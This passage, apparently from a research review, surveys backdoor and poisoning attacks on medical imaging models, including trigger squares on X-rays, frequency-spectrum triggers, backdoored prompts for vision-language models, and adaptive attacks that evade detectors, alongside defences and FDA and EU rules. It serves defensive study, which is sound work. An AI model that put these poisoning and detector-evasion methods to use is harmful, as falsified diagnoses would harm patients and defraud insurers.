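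Monitoring the model's accuracy in use wouldn't help much either. If one patient in 1,000 is sick and has the trigger on their X-ray, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.9%. Nwadike and colleagues measured the same effect on a real model. With the trigger on 0.1% of the test images, the AUROC was at best 0.852, and with the trigger on 1% it was 0.847. It dropped noticeably, to 0.761, only when the trigger was on 10% of the images.

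If the developers take their test images from a collection the attacker has already poisoned, predictions that match the false labels are counted as correct. With 5% of the test images poisoned, the invented model would score 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 95% = 90.25%, slightly above its 90% on clean images.

A backdoor can leave a model's clean accuracy almost unchanged. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, stamped a white square of 3 × 3 pixels onto 1% of 4,708 chest X-rays, or about 47 images. The attack success rate was 98.9%. Clean accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for models trained without poison. The images were only 28 × 28 pixels, however, so the square covered more than 1% of each one. When 10% of the images were poisoned, average clean accuracy fell to 75.6% and varied widely between training runs, so an attacker who poisons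 too many images risks discovery.

Khan and Abusaqer found that backdoors lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 1.2 percentage points, while random label flips lowered it by up to seven.

### Who could mark both the training images and the patient's?

A backdoor requires access to the training process and, later, to the image the model reads. In the attacks described here, someone also has to change the training labels.

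A dermatologist who photographs patients, labels the photographs for a training set and later bills an insurer would have everything needed to plant and use a hidden trigger. So would a clinic that contributes to a shared model. A radiographer, who takes the X-rays, could mark both training images and new ones but usually doesn't write the diagnosis. The radiographer could mark only healthy patients' X-rays, so that every label stays correct and the mark still appears with the label "healthy". But the model can recognize those X-rays as healthy without the mark, so it is less likely to learn to rely on the mark.

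A company that trains a model and runs it on its own cloud server also has both kinds of access. It hardly needs a trigger, though, because it could change the answer it sends to the hospital.

Two people could also carry out the attack together. An employee of the developer might poison the training data, and a patient might wear the trigger, such as a sticker next to a mole. The trigger would have to work when photographed from different distances and in different light. The medical experiments in this section all added the trigger to the image file instead.

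An attacker who can alter the patient's image could instead use an evasion attack, which doesn't require changing the training data. A backdoor's main advantage is that its trigger can be reused, which saves work at the time of diagnosis.

### Black and white squares on chest X-rays

Nwadike and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 diseases. They put black squares on 40% of the training images, relabeled those images as showing only the target disease, and trained a DenseNet-121. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the target disease a probability of at least 60% on an X-ray that didn't show it.

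A trigger consisting of a 3 × 3 pixel square in the centre of the image worked between 99.4% and 99.9% of the time, depending on when training stopped. When its position varied at random, it worked between 96.3% and 99.4% of the time. The AUROC on clean images reached 0.851, about the same as in the control without a trigger (0.846).

A single black pixel also reached 100%, but only at its best. At some stages of training, the model diagnosed X-rays with the pixel as accurately as clean ones. An attacker who only supplies data can't decide when training stops, so they couldn't rely on a single pixel. Best-case figures also overstate success, since even the control without a trigger had a "success rate" of 57% at its best.

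The 40% poisoning rate is a bigger weakness, because anyone who can mark and relabel that much of such a large collection has nearly full control of it. Tamang's result at 1% suggests that far fewer poisoned images may be enough, but that experiment used much smaller images and only two classes.

Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, attacked COVID-Net, an existing open-source network that sorted chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They added a light square of 5 × 5 pixels near the lower right corner of 698 of 6,978 training images, relabeled those 698 as the target class and trained the published model further. The attack success rate was 99.3% with "normal" or "pneumonia" as the target and 100% with "COVID-19".

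This backdoor was easier to notice. The original model had an accuracy of 94.3%, while the backdoored versions scored between 78.7% and 88.7% on clean images. Matsuo and Takemoto suggested that the trigger disturbed the boundary between COVID-19 and other pneumonia because the two look so similar. A developer who compared the versions would notice a drop of that size, but someone who downloaded only the backdoored version would have nothing to compare it with.

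They also simulated a user who downloads the backdoored model and trains it further on 6,980 clean X-rays. This weakened the backdoor considerably but did not remove it. Accuracy on clean images recovered to between 90.7% and 96.0%, but the measured attack success rate was still 60.0% to 80.7%. These success rates count all 150 marked test images, including the 50 that really belonged to the target class. Of the other 100, the trigger still worked on at least 40 with "pneumonia" as the target, 60 with "COVID-19" and 71 with "normal".

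### Triggers in the frequency spectrum

A doctor may notice a trigger that is a square in the image. *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a trigger that is spread over the whole image instead. It relies on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that set the overall shading to fine ones that form the detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the information about where things are, so an image stays recognizable even if the amplitudes change somewhat.

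The attacker chooses an everyday photograph as the trigger image and blends its amplitudes into those of the medical image:

$$A' = \big[(1-\alpha)\,A_x + \alpha\,A_t\big]\cdot M + A_x\cdot(1-M)$$

$A_x$ and $A_t$ are the amplitudes of the medical image and the trigger image. The mask $M$ limits the blending to the broadest waves, about 4% of the total, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they are blended. With $\alpha = 0.15$, a wave with an amplitude of 100 in a skin photograph and 200 in the trigger image gets a new amplitude of 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 200 = 115. The attacker then rebuilds the picture from the new amplitudes and the original phases, so the lesion stays where it was and only the shading changes slightly.

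Blending any photograph into an image changes its shading, so the model might react to photographs other than the trigger. In a first version, other photographs set off the backdoor 83% of the time. Feng and colleagues therefore added training images blended with other photographs but labeled correctly, which reduced the rate to 7%.

A test of the frequency trigger used 25,331 skin photographs in eight diagnostic classes, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The attack success rate was 99.5%, and accuracy on clean images was 85.4%, compared with 86.2% without poisoning. A plain white square did at least as well as a trigger, with a 99.9% success rate and 86.1% clean accuracy. The frequency trigger's advantage in this test was that it was harder to see and harder for some of the usual backdoor detectors to find.

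The frequency trigger had a clearer advantage when the model had to outline kidney tumours on CT. The attack aimed to make the model label tumour as healthy kidney. With 30% of the training data poisoned, the model did so for 71.4% of the tumour's pixels, compared with 59.0% when the trigger was a white square. Another trigger, which warps the image slightly, managed only 21.7% because it shifts the edges that the model has to trace. On a third task, finding image faults in endoscopy video, the frequency trigger worked only 16.6% of the time. Backdoors that are nearly perfect in a classifier may therefore work poorly in other kinds of medical software.

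The table shows the results for classification.

| Study | Training images | Poisoning rate | Performance on clean images, without and with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues | Chest X-rays, from a collection of 112,120 | 40% | AUROC 0.846 and 0.851 | 99.4–99.9% |
| Matsuo and Takemoto | 6,978 chest X-rays | 10% | 94.3% and 78.7–88.7% | 99.3–100% |
| Feng and colleagues | Skin photographs, from a collection of 25,331 | 10% | 86.2% and 85.4% | 99.5% |
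| Tamang | 4,708 small chest X-rays | 1% | 86.6% and 86.9% | 98.9% |

### Backdoors in the model a hospital starts from

Because medical developers commonly start from a pretrained model, an attacker could plant the backdoor there and never touch the hospital's data.

Matsuo and Takemoto (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Transfer Learning from Natural Images*, planted a backdoor in ten common networks pretrained on everyday photographs. They put a small white square on 10,000 of 100,000 photographs and labeled those "tench", a kind of fish. They then retrained every layer of each network on 1,800 clean chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The backdoor generally survived this retraining.

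The backdoor did not survive in VGG-16, VGG-19 or MobileNet, where the trigger succeeded about as often as chance. Matsuo and Takemoto thought these networks were too small to have the spare capacity to retain a backdoor. That doesn't fit VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights, since the backdoor survived in DenseNet-121, which has about 8 million.

The attacker also may not get the diagnosis they want. A pneumonia model has no "tench" label, so the trigger pushes images towards whichever diagnosis now uses that part of the network. The researchers reported the success rate for the diagnosis that the trigger produced most often. A fraudster who needs "pneumonia" would have to test the finished model to find out whether the trigger produces "normal" instead.

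### A backdoor in the prompt

Foundation models, which are large models that developers pretrain on very big datasets and others then adapt to many tasks, offer a more precise way to plant a trigger. The medical ones discussed here have an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and sentences into vectors. To classify a slide, the software compares the slide's vector with the vector of a sentence for each possible class, such as "A histopathology image of [class]", and chooses the closest match.

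The wording of these sentences affects accuracy. In prompt learning, developers replace the fixed words with a short series of vectors, called a prompt, and train only those vectors, leaving both encoders unchanged. This takes few images and little computing power, so it suits hospitals with little data.

Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, imagined a hospital that sends a few labeled images to an outside company and gets back a tailored prompt. A malicious company would solve

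$$\min_{P,\,\delta}\ \sum_{D_c} L\big(f(x;P),\,y\big) + \sum_{D_p} L\big(f(B(x);P),\,t\big), \qquad B(x) = (x+\delta)\oplus p, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

This is the earlier training formula, except that the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and the attacker trains the prompt $P$ and faint noise $\delta$ together. The operator $\oplus$ pastes in a patch $p$, a small logo or symbol of the kind that often appears on medical images. The noise and patch together form the trigger.

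In the main demonstration, the hospital supplies 32 images for each of nine kinds of bowel tissue, or 288 in all. The model, PLIP, was pretrained on pathology images. With an unpoisoned prompt, it is 90.8% accurate. The table shows how the backdoor depends on the share of poisoned images.

| Poisoned share of the 288 images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9% | 58.6% |
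| 2% | 91.3% | 71.9% |
| 3% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| 5% | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 84.7% | 100% |

Hanif and colleagues describe their standard setting both as 5% and as eight images, but eight out of 288 is 2.8%. The attack success rate is above 90% either way. However, the attack needs a minimum amount of data overall. With only two images per class instead of 32, it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

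*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with four foundation models and six datasets of X-rays and pathology images, in twelve combinations. The attack success rate ranged from 82.0% to 100%. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most three percentage points in eleven combinations and by eleven points in the other.

Both groups call the noise imperceptible, but its limit is eight grey levels. Bortsova and colleagues could already see changes about a third that size on chest X-rays, though hardly on pathology slides. The 24 × 24 pixel patch is visible.

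It is also unclear how much of the attack's success depends on a backdoor. The attacker computes the noise on the model's own encoders and can add it to any image, so it closely resembles a universal perturbation, which needs no poisoning. In the PLIP experiment, the patch alone succeeded 82.8% of the time and the noise alone 93.7%. Neither group reports how well such noise works if the attacker optimizes it against an unpoisoned prompt.

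Two other results suggest that the answer varies from model to model. On BioMedCLIP, a model pretrained on many kinds of medical image, a plain patch with no computed noise succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, so a prompt can carry a backdoor. But after Khan and colleagues trained a fresh prompt on clean images as a defence, the old trigger still worked on 54% of COVID-19 X-rays with BioMedCLIP, compared with only 5% with MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model.

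### Does the backdoor carry over to other models?

A prompt is a small file that people can easily share, so a backdoored one might end up in a model for which nobody designed it. Khan and colleagues trained a prompt and its noise on one foundation model and applied both, unchanged, to another. They compared the result with an attack made specifically for that second model:

$$\text{BAD} = \text{success of the model's own attack} - \text{success of the transferred attack}$$

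A backdoor accuracy difference (BAD) near zero means that the transferred backdoor works almost as well as a custom-made one. They also calculated the equivalent difference for clean accuracy.

Backdoors from MedCLIP worked very well on BioMedCLIP. Their success rate was within 0.1 of that of BioMedCLIP's own backdoors, which succeeded almost every time, so the transferred ones must have succeeded about 90% of the time or more. Backdoors from BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. Between the two pathology models, PLIP and QuiltNet, transfer depended heavily on the dataset and little on the direction. It was worst on the bowel tissue images and best on a collection of digestive-system slides, where transferred backdoors succeeded about as often as the model's own.

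On those digestive-system slides, though, clean accuracy dropped substantially after the transfer. A hospital that tested the prompt would probably notice the drop and discard the prompt before the backdoor could be used. Part of the apparent success may also be ordinary misclassification, since a model that is often wrong will sometimes output the attacker's target label by chance. The transfers from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP are better evidence that a shared prompt could spread a backdoor. The experiments covered only pairs of models within the same specialty.

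### What the attacker is supposed to want

Evasion studies typically assume an attacker who profits from a false diagnosis, but most backdoor papers describe in detail what the attacker can do without giving a motive.

| Study | Assumed attacker | Stated motive or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues | Someone with special access to the training data | Higher payments, drug and device approvals |
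| Matsuo and Takemoto | A contributor to an open-source project | Harm to public health, distorted case counts |
| Feng and colleagues | An outside firm that trains the model, or a participant in federated learning | Wrong or missed diagnoses |
| Hanif and colleagues | A company that supplies prompts | None |
| Khan and colleagues | The same, or someone who posts prompts in a public repository | None |
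| Tamang | Someone who can alter part of the training data | None |

Nwadike and colleagues took the fraud motive from Finlayson's work and added an estimate that fraud accounts for 3% to 15% of American health spending, or roughly $100 billion to $500 billion a year. They didn't explain why a fraudster would choose a backdoor over an easier method.

Matsuo and Takemoto considered a different kind of harm. False negatives could help an epidemic spread, false positives could distress patients, and enough of either could distort official case counts. This attacker would want to cause disruption, or perhaps to make an outbreak look larger or smaller than it was. To shift a national count, however, someone would have to put the trigger on many X-rays across many hospitals, which is much harder than contributing code to an open-source project.

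The prompt supplier controls the training but has no obvious use for a false diagnosis and no access to the hospital's images after delivery. Finlayson's dermatologist, by contrast, wants false diagnoses and controls the photographs but has no say in how the insurer trains its model. To profit, the supplier would need to sell the trigger to someone who could use it, such as a clinic submitting images to an insurer that uses the same prompt. Someone who posts prompts in a public repository doesn't know who will download them.

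## Which defences work, and what do regulators require?

Defenders can change the model or control who can alter the images and labels that reach it. Most research is on changing the model, and most of that deals with evasion.

### Training on the worst case

The most widely studied defence against evasion is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model while they train it, and teach it to give the correct answer anyway. Dong and colleagues write this as

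$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner part of adversarial training, developers search, as an attacker would, for the perturbation that raises the loss most on each training image, usually with PGD. In the outer part, they train the model as usual on the perturbed images. They have to recompute the perturbations throughout training because old ones stop working as the weights change. With ten PGD steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as long.

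The invented linear classifier, in which many tiny changes raised a healthy X-ray's score from −3 to +7, helps explain why adversarial training can reduce accuracy. The model trains on the altered X-ray, which is still labeled healthy. The easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink the many small weights and rely on a few strong signs of disease. But some of the weak signs captured by those small weights were real evidence, which the model then loses.

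*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) covers five public image collections. Under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, with an epsilon of 4/255, models that relied on nonrobust features had a balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) of 0%. Adversarially trained models scored 57% to 74% under attack and 73% to 84% on unaltered images.

### What robustness costs

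Dong and colleagues' benchmark compares ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on the same tasks. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack with an epsilon of 8/255, which is eight grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ordinary, unaltered | Adversarially trained, unaltered | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
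| Retina, two classes | 71.3% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| Retina, four classes | 50.0% | 46.7% | 0.0% | 28.3% |
| Skin, two classes | 64.9% | 61.2% | 1.6% | 34.8% |
| Skin, three classes | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.1% | 20.9% |

Eight grey levels is a large perturbation. With a perturbation of one grey level, the adversarially trained models scored one to four percentage points lower than on unaltered images, while the ordinary models fell to between 6.7% and 36.9%.

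These classifiers still perform poorly. An accuracy of 42.1% on a two-class task is worse than random guessing. A model that gave the same answer for every image would be right about half the time, and no perturbation could change that. A model trained with MART, another method in the benchmark, scored 55.0% on unaltered retinal photographs and 49.2% under the same attack, so it may partly have learned to ignore the image. The retinal test set also has only 240 images.

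The loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on the method and the network. A method called HAT scored 68.6% on unaltered skin photographs in the two-class task, above the ordinary model, but only 22.3% under attack. On the four-class retinal task, HAT lowered the accuracy of a large network, Wide-ResNet, by 2.5 points on unaltered images (63.7% to 61.2%) and raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 43.9%. MobileNetV2, a small network, reached only 27.5% under attack. Rodriguez and colleagues had found that a simple five-layer network withstood attacks better than larger ones, but they tested models without a defence. A developer who uses adversarial training may be better off with a large network.

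On chest X-rays labeled for 14 diseases, adversarial training with an epsilon of 4/255 raised AUROC on unaltered images from 0.710 to 0.736. Under a PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most one grey level, the ordinary model's AUROC was 0.233 and the adversarially trained model's was 0.659. Dong and colleagues think that small perturbations act as extra training images. That is plausible, since the models learned from only 8,000 X-rays, but the gain on unaltered images might disappear with a larger training set.

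Adversarial training also made segmentation models much more robust, while only slightly lowering their scores on unaltered images. PGD at eight grey levels cut an ordinary model's Dice score for skin lesions from 88.3% to 14.0%. An adversarially trained model scored 86.7% on unaltered images and 69.4% under attack.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often attacks happen. If adversarial training loses $c$ points of accuracy on unaltered images and gains $g$ points on attacked ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of attacked images exceeds

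$$a = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

For the two-class retinal model in the table, the threshold is 12.5 / (12.5 + 42.1), or 23% of all images. It is 10% for the two-class skin model and 5% for the large retinal network. If a wrong answer on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold for the first model falls to about 3%, still far more than most clinics could expect. On these numbers, adversarial training is hard to justify for a retinal screening programme unless its developers can reduce the loss of accuracy on unattacked images to nearly zero, as they did on chest X-rays.

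Not every study lets readers make this calculation. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of robustness benchmarks outside medicine, notes that researchers usually report a robust model's accuracy with and without attack but omit the ordinary model's accuracy, so readers can't see how much accuracy was lost by making the model robust. Dong and colleagues' own test of vision-language models also lacks an undefended model for comparison. On one chest X-ray collection, the best of their three defended models had an AUROC of 0.702 without attack and 0.541 under attack.

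Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the kind of change used in training. If that training limited how much each pixel could change, it did not cover adversarial patches, which have no such limit, or a word written in the corner of the image.

Other defences clean the image before an ordinary model is applied to it. MedRDF, which Dong and colleagues describe, makes many noisy copies of an image, removes the noise from each and takes a majority vote over the model's predictions. It works without retraining the model. But the sign of disease may occupy only a few pixels, and a denoiser can remove it along with the perturbation. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) points out that such methods also offer no guarantees when they fail to remove a perturbation.

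### Why a 98% detector doesn't settle the matter

The study by Ma and colleagues that found medical models so easy to attack also found the attacks easy to detect. One of their detectors measures how closely an image resembles the training images of the class that the model assigned to it:

$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$X_k$ is the set of training images in class $k$, $z$ is the model's raw class scores, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. An attacked image tends to have unusual scores for its supposed class, so its density $KD$ is low.

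This detector had an AUROC above 99% against four attacks on retinal, chest and skin images. A random forest that used features from the network's second-to-last layer stayed above 98%. The other two detectors were less reliable, and one fell to 64.8% on skin photographs attacked with FGSM. Ma and colleagues think detection works because the perturbations shift the model's attention from the lesion to parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis. On everyday photographs, similar detectors often score below 80% against some of the same attacks.

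A detector with an AUROC of 98% can still raise many false alarms when attacked images are rare. If one image in 10,000 has been attacked, a detector that catches 99% of attacked images and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones will flag about ten attacked images and 1,000 normal ones in a set of 100,000.

Small perturbations are also harder to detect. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained detectors for CT, mammography and brain MRI. At an epsilon of 0.004, their best detector recognized PGD images with 100% accuracy on CT and mammography and 90% on MRI. Accuracy fell with smaller perturbations, but these also do less damage. They also compared detection with adversarial training on test sets in which half the images had been attacked.

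| Defence | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The rows aren't quite comparable because Joel and colleagues left attacked images out of the calculation when the detector correctly removed them. The detector's scores on CT and mammography are therefore almost exactly the original model's accuracy on unaltered images (75.4% and 76.4%). Patients whose images the detector removed also get no answer from the model, whereas an adversarially trained model gives every patient an answer.

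The most serious objection is that none of the attacks in Ma and colleagues' experiments was designed to avoid the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a perturbation that changes the diagnosis while keeping the image's features close to normal. *Medical Aegis* (2021) reports that such adaptive attacks can get past both the diagnostic model and the detector. It attributes this to the sensitivity of medical features, which lets an attacker push them towards normal values as easily as away from them. The paper also proposes a defence and calls it the first to withstand strong adaptive attacks on medical images, though that claim rests on the attacks tried so far.

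Ma's detectors would probably still catch a standard attack run from a public software library. They offer much less protection against a skilled attacker who has a copy of them.

### Where did the training data come from?

Developers can start defending against poisoning by recording data provenance, meaning where each training image and label came from and who has changed it since. When an image enters the collection, they compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. Before training, they compute the hash again and compare the two.

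Some very large image collections outside medicine are only lists of web addresses. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite research showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of such a collection by buying expired web domains on the list and putting new pictures there. A hash of each picture, recorded the day the list was compiled, would expose any swaps.

Hashes can protect labels as well. Developers would catch the label flips that Kulkarni and colleagues tested by comparing the training labels with the original radiology reports. But if an insider writes a false report, the label will match it. Provenance is then useful mainly after developers discover the insider, because they can remove everything that person supplied and retrain the model.

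### Cleaning with 22 verified images

Inspecting training images by eye is a poor safeguard. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the images that had altered pixels but correct labels.

Their own method, SAGE, starts from a few images that an expert has examined closely and confirmed as clean or poisoned. A network trained on a separate collection turns every image into a feature vector $z$. For each unverified image $i$, SAGE then estimates the probability of poisoning as a weighted average over the verified images $j$:

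$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau \cdot \text{sim}(z_i,z_j))\, g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau \cdot \text{sim}(z_i,z_j))}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, sim is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ sets how much more the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if its score is at least 0.5. Suppose there are two verified poisons and 20 verified clean images, and $\tau$ is 10. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to the poisons and 0.5 to the clean images scores 0.85, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.6, it would score 0.21 and SAGE would keep it.

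SAGE, given 22 verified images, two of them poisoned, found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images among 50,000 everyday photographs. It cut the success rate of three attacks that use no trigger to 5% or less. Between a third and a half of the images it removed were clean, but it removed no more than 2% of the collection. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, whose success rates fell from about 90% to between 13% and 46%.

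Han and colleagues did not test their method on medical images. Their feature network was trained on everyday photographs, and its measure of similarity may not suit X-rays. The method also assumes that somebody has already found two poisoned images. A hospital that knows it has been attacked might find them with the help of a forensic expert, but one that only wants to check a new collection has no known poisoned images to start from.

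### Two groups under one label

Two older methods look for backdoors without any verified examples. If an attacker has added a trigger mark to X-rays of sick patients and labeled them "healthy", the images with that label include both healthy lungs and diseased lungs with the trigger. The model classifies both as healthy but based on different features, so its activations (the numbers computed inside the network) should form two groups.

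The spectral signature method finds the direction $v$ along which the activations of one class vary most. It scores each image by how far its activations $a_i$ lie from the class average $\bar{a}$ in that direction:

$$s_i = \langle a_i - \bar{a},\ v\rangle^2$$

Activation clustering instead splits each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. It can also split a clean class in two, so Tamang flagged the smaller cluster only if it contained at most 35% of the class.

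He tested both methods on the small chest X-rays with a white square as the trigger. Activation clustering caught an average of at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at each poisoning rate (1%, 5% and 10%), and it raised no false alarms on clean data. The spectral method's AUROC fell from 0.986 at 1% to 0.894 at 10%. A score that combined the two methods had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at all three rates.

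On everyday photographs, both methods failed at a poisoning rate of 10%. Clustering flagged nothing and the spectral method was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.545, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. The 35% limit may explain the failure of clustering. If the target class makes up a share $q$ of the collection and the attacker adds a share $p$ to it, the poisoned part of that class is

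$$\frac{p}{q+p}$$

Each of the ten photograph classes made up 10% of its collection, so poisoned images made up half of the target class, well above the limit. The target class in the X-ray collection was larger (25.8%), and poisoned images made up only 28% of it. By the same formula, an attacker who poisoned about 14% of the X-rays would also exceed the limit. Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed.

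Tamang's results are the most encouraging for backdoor detection in medical images, but they come from tiny images with a very obvious trigger. Tamang did not test triggers designed to avoid detection, such as Feng and colleagues' frequency trigger.

Prompt backdoors may be harder to detect, because clustering the image features might miss them. Khan and colleagues found in *BAPLe++* that marked images did not form a separate cluster, probably because part of the backdoor is in the prompt and not in the image features.

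### Repairing a backdoored prompt

Khan and colleagues' defence, DePLe, replaces the suspicious prompt. It trains a new one on a small set of clean images, with a loss that rewards correct answers and distance from the old prompt:

$$\min_{P}\ L_{\text{ce}} - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big\|f_T(t_i') - f_T(t_i)\big\|^2$$

$L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual classification loss, $c$ is the number of classes, and $f_T$ is the text encoder. $t_i'$ is the description of class $i$ with the old prompt, and $t_i$ is the description with the new prompt $P$.

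DePLe reduced the attack success rate to between 5% and 67%, depending on the model and the images. In nine of twelve combinations, it did better than all four simple image treatments, which included blurring and JPEG compression. Some of those treatments greatly reduced accuracy on unattacked images. Pixel deflection, for example, cut a chest X-ray model's accuracy from 61.0% to 34.3%. DePLe often improved accuracy on unattacked images, for example from 87.8% to 94.3% for PLIP on bowel tissue.

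An attack success rate of 67% after the repair is still far too high for a clinic. Khan and colleagues left testing against attackers who know about DePLe to future work. A hospital with enough clean, labeled images to run DePLe could instead discard the supplied prompt and train its own, so that no outside company handles it.

### Signatures, third parties and human readers

Hashing can protect a patient's scan as well as training data. The scanner computes a hash when it captures the image and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the scanner produced. DICOM, the standard format for radiology images, already supports digital signatures.

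A valid signature that covers the metadata as well as the image rules out any change to the file after it was signed, whether a perturbation, a trigger, an added tumour or an inserted word. The check works however clever the attack is, which is a big advantage over detectors. But legitimate changes, such as compression or cropping, also invalidate the signature, so the hospital or payer has to check the original file before processing it. The secret key also has to be kept from the clinic's own staff, because a dishonest clinic could use it to sign altered files.

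Another option is third-party processing. The scanner sends its images directly to an independent organization, which runs the model and reports the result to the payer. The provider can't edit the file in between and can't easily run thousands of test images through the model. But patients' images leave the hospital, and the third party becomes an attractive target for attackers.

| Change | Signature at capture | Third party runs the model | A doctor reviews the image |
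|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the camera lens | Does not help | Does not help | Usually notices it |
| Perturbation added to the clinic's file | Exposes it | Prevents it | Can still read the image correctly |
| Tumour added or removed in the PACS | Exposes it | Protects the model's copy only | Often misses it |
| Photograph of another patient's mole | Does not help | Does not help | May notice if earlier photographs exist |
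| Wrong label in the training data | Does not help | Does not help | A second reader may disagree |

Signing an image at capture can't protect against a patch on the lens or a sticker on the patient's skin, because either would already be in the picture when the camera signs it.

Human review works best where signatures are least useful, and also works very well against perturbations. Joel and colleagues warn that relying on algorithms without human intervention could be dangerous and irresponsible, even if it saves money. But reviewing every image removes much of the saving a payer hoped for.

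A payer may not need to review every image to deter fraud. Suppose a clinic gains $180 from each perturbed photograph and faces a penalty of $500,000. If a dermatologist rechecks one image in 1,000 and exposes half of the frauds among them, the expected penalty is 0.001 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $250 per perturbed image, which is more than the $180 gain. Proving fraud is hard, because a harmless mole that the model classified as melanoma looks like an ordinary error. Only a run of such errors from one clinic, or a failed signature check, would suggest tampering.

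### The FDA's guidance

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is final guidance, but its recommendations are not binding. The FDA issued it on 3 February to replace the June 2025 version. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA revised the guidance to match new rules on quality management, using a procedure meant for minor changes and clarifications.

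The binding requirements come from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. According to a summary by the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, manufacturers must supply a list of the device's software components and a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after the device goes on sale. If this information is missing, the FDA can put an application on hold. FDA guidance also recommends threat models and penetration testing.

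Regulators' security requirements mostly concern keeping intruders out of the software. A device could pass a thorough penetration test and still fail on an X-ray perturbed by one grey level, because the X-ray is still a valid file and the software processes it as intended.

*FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft on the software in these devices, covering a product's whole life from design to monitoring after sale. In the draft, the FDA lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to such devices. It asks manufacturers to manage these risks but does not set a standard attack that a model must withstand. In early 2026 the FDA still had the final version on its "B-list", the lower-priority part of its plan for new guidance.

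Both documents apply to medical devices. A model that an insurer uses only to check claims probably isn't a medical device, so the FDA's rules may not cover the scenario that worried Finlayson and colleagues most.

Other American policy is no more specific about testing. According to Tamang, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organizations, previewed guidance in November 2025 that lists model poisoning and adversarial attacks as threats that need dedicated defences. An executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools, but does not mention poisoning.

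### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the FDA's guidance, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is legally binding. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it explicitly names data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, providers (the companies that supply the systems) must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control these attacks.

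Article 15 doesn't specify an attack, an epsilon or a minimum accuracy under attack. A manufacturer could argue that signed images and human review are appropriate measures for its product, and for many radiology models they might be a better choice than adversarial training.

The duty does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already need approval under other EU laws. Those products included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

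## Has anyone attacked a clinical imaging model for gain?

Researchers have carried out these attacks many times in experiments. Keyword searches of the web and the news up to October 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone doing the same to an imaging model in clinical use, for money or any other reason.

### None found, or none occurred?

The searches did not go through the AI incident databases entry by entry. They also did not cover court files, prosecutions for health fraud or forged scans, regulators' enforcement notices, or the FDA's reports on faulty devices. Any of these could contain a case.

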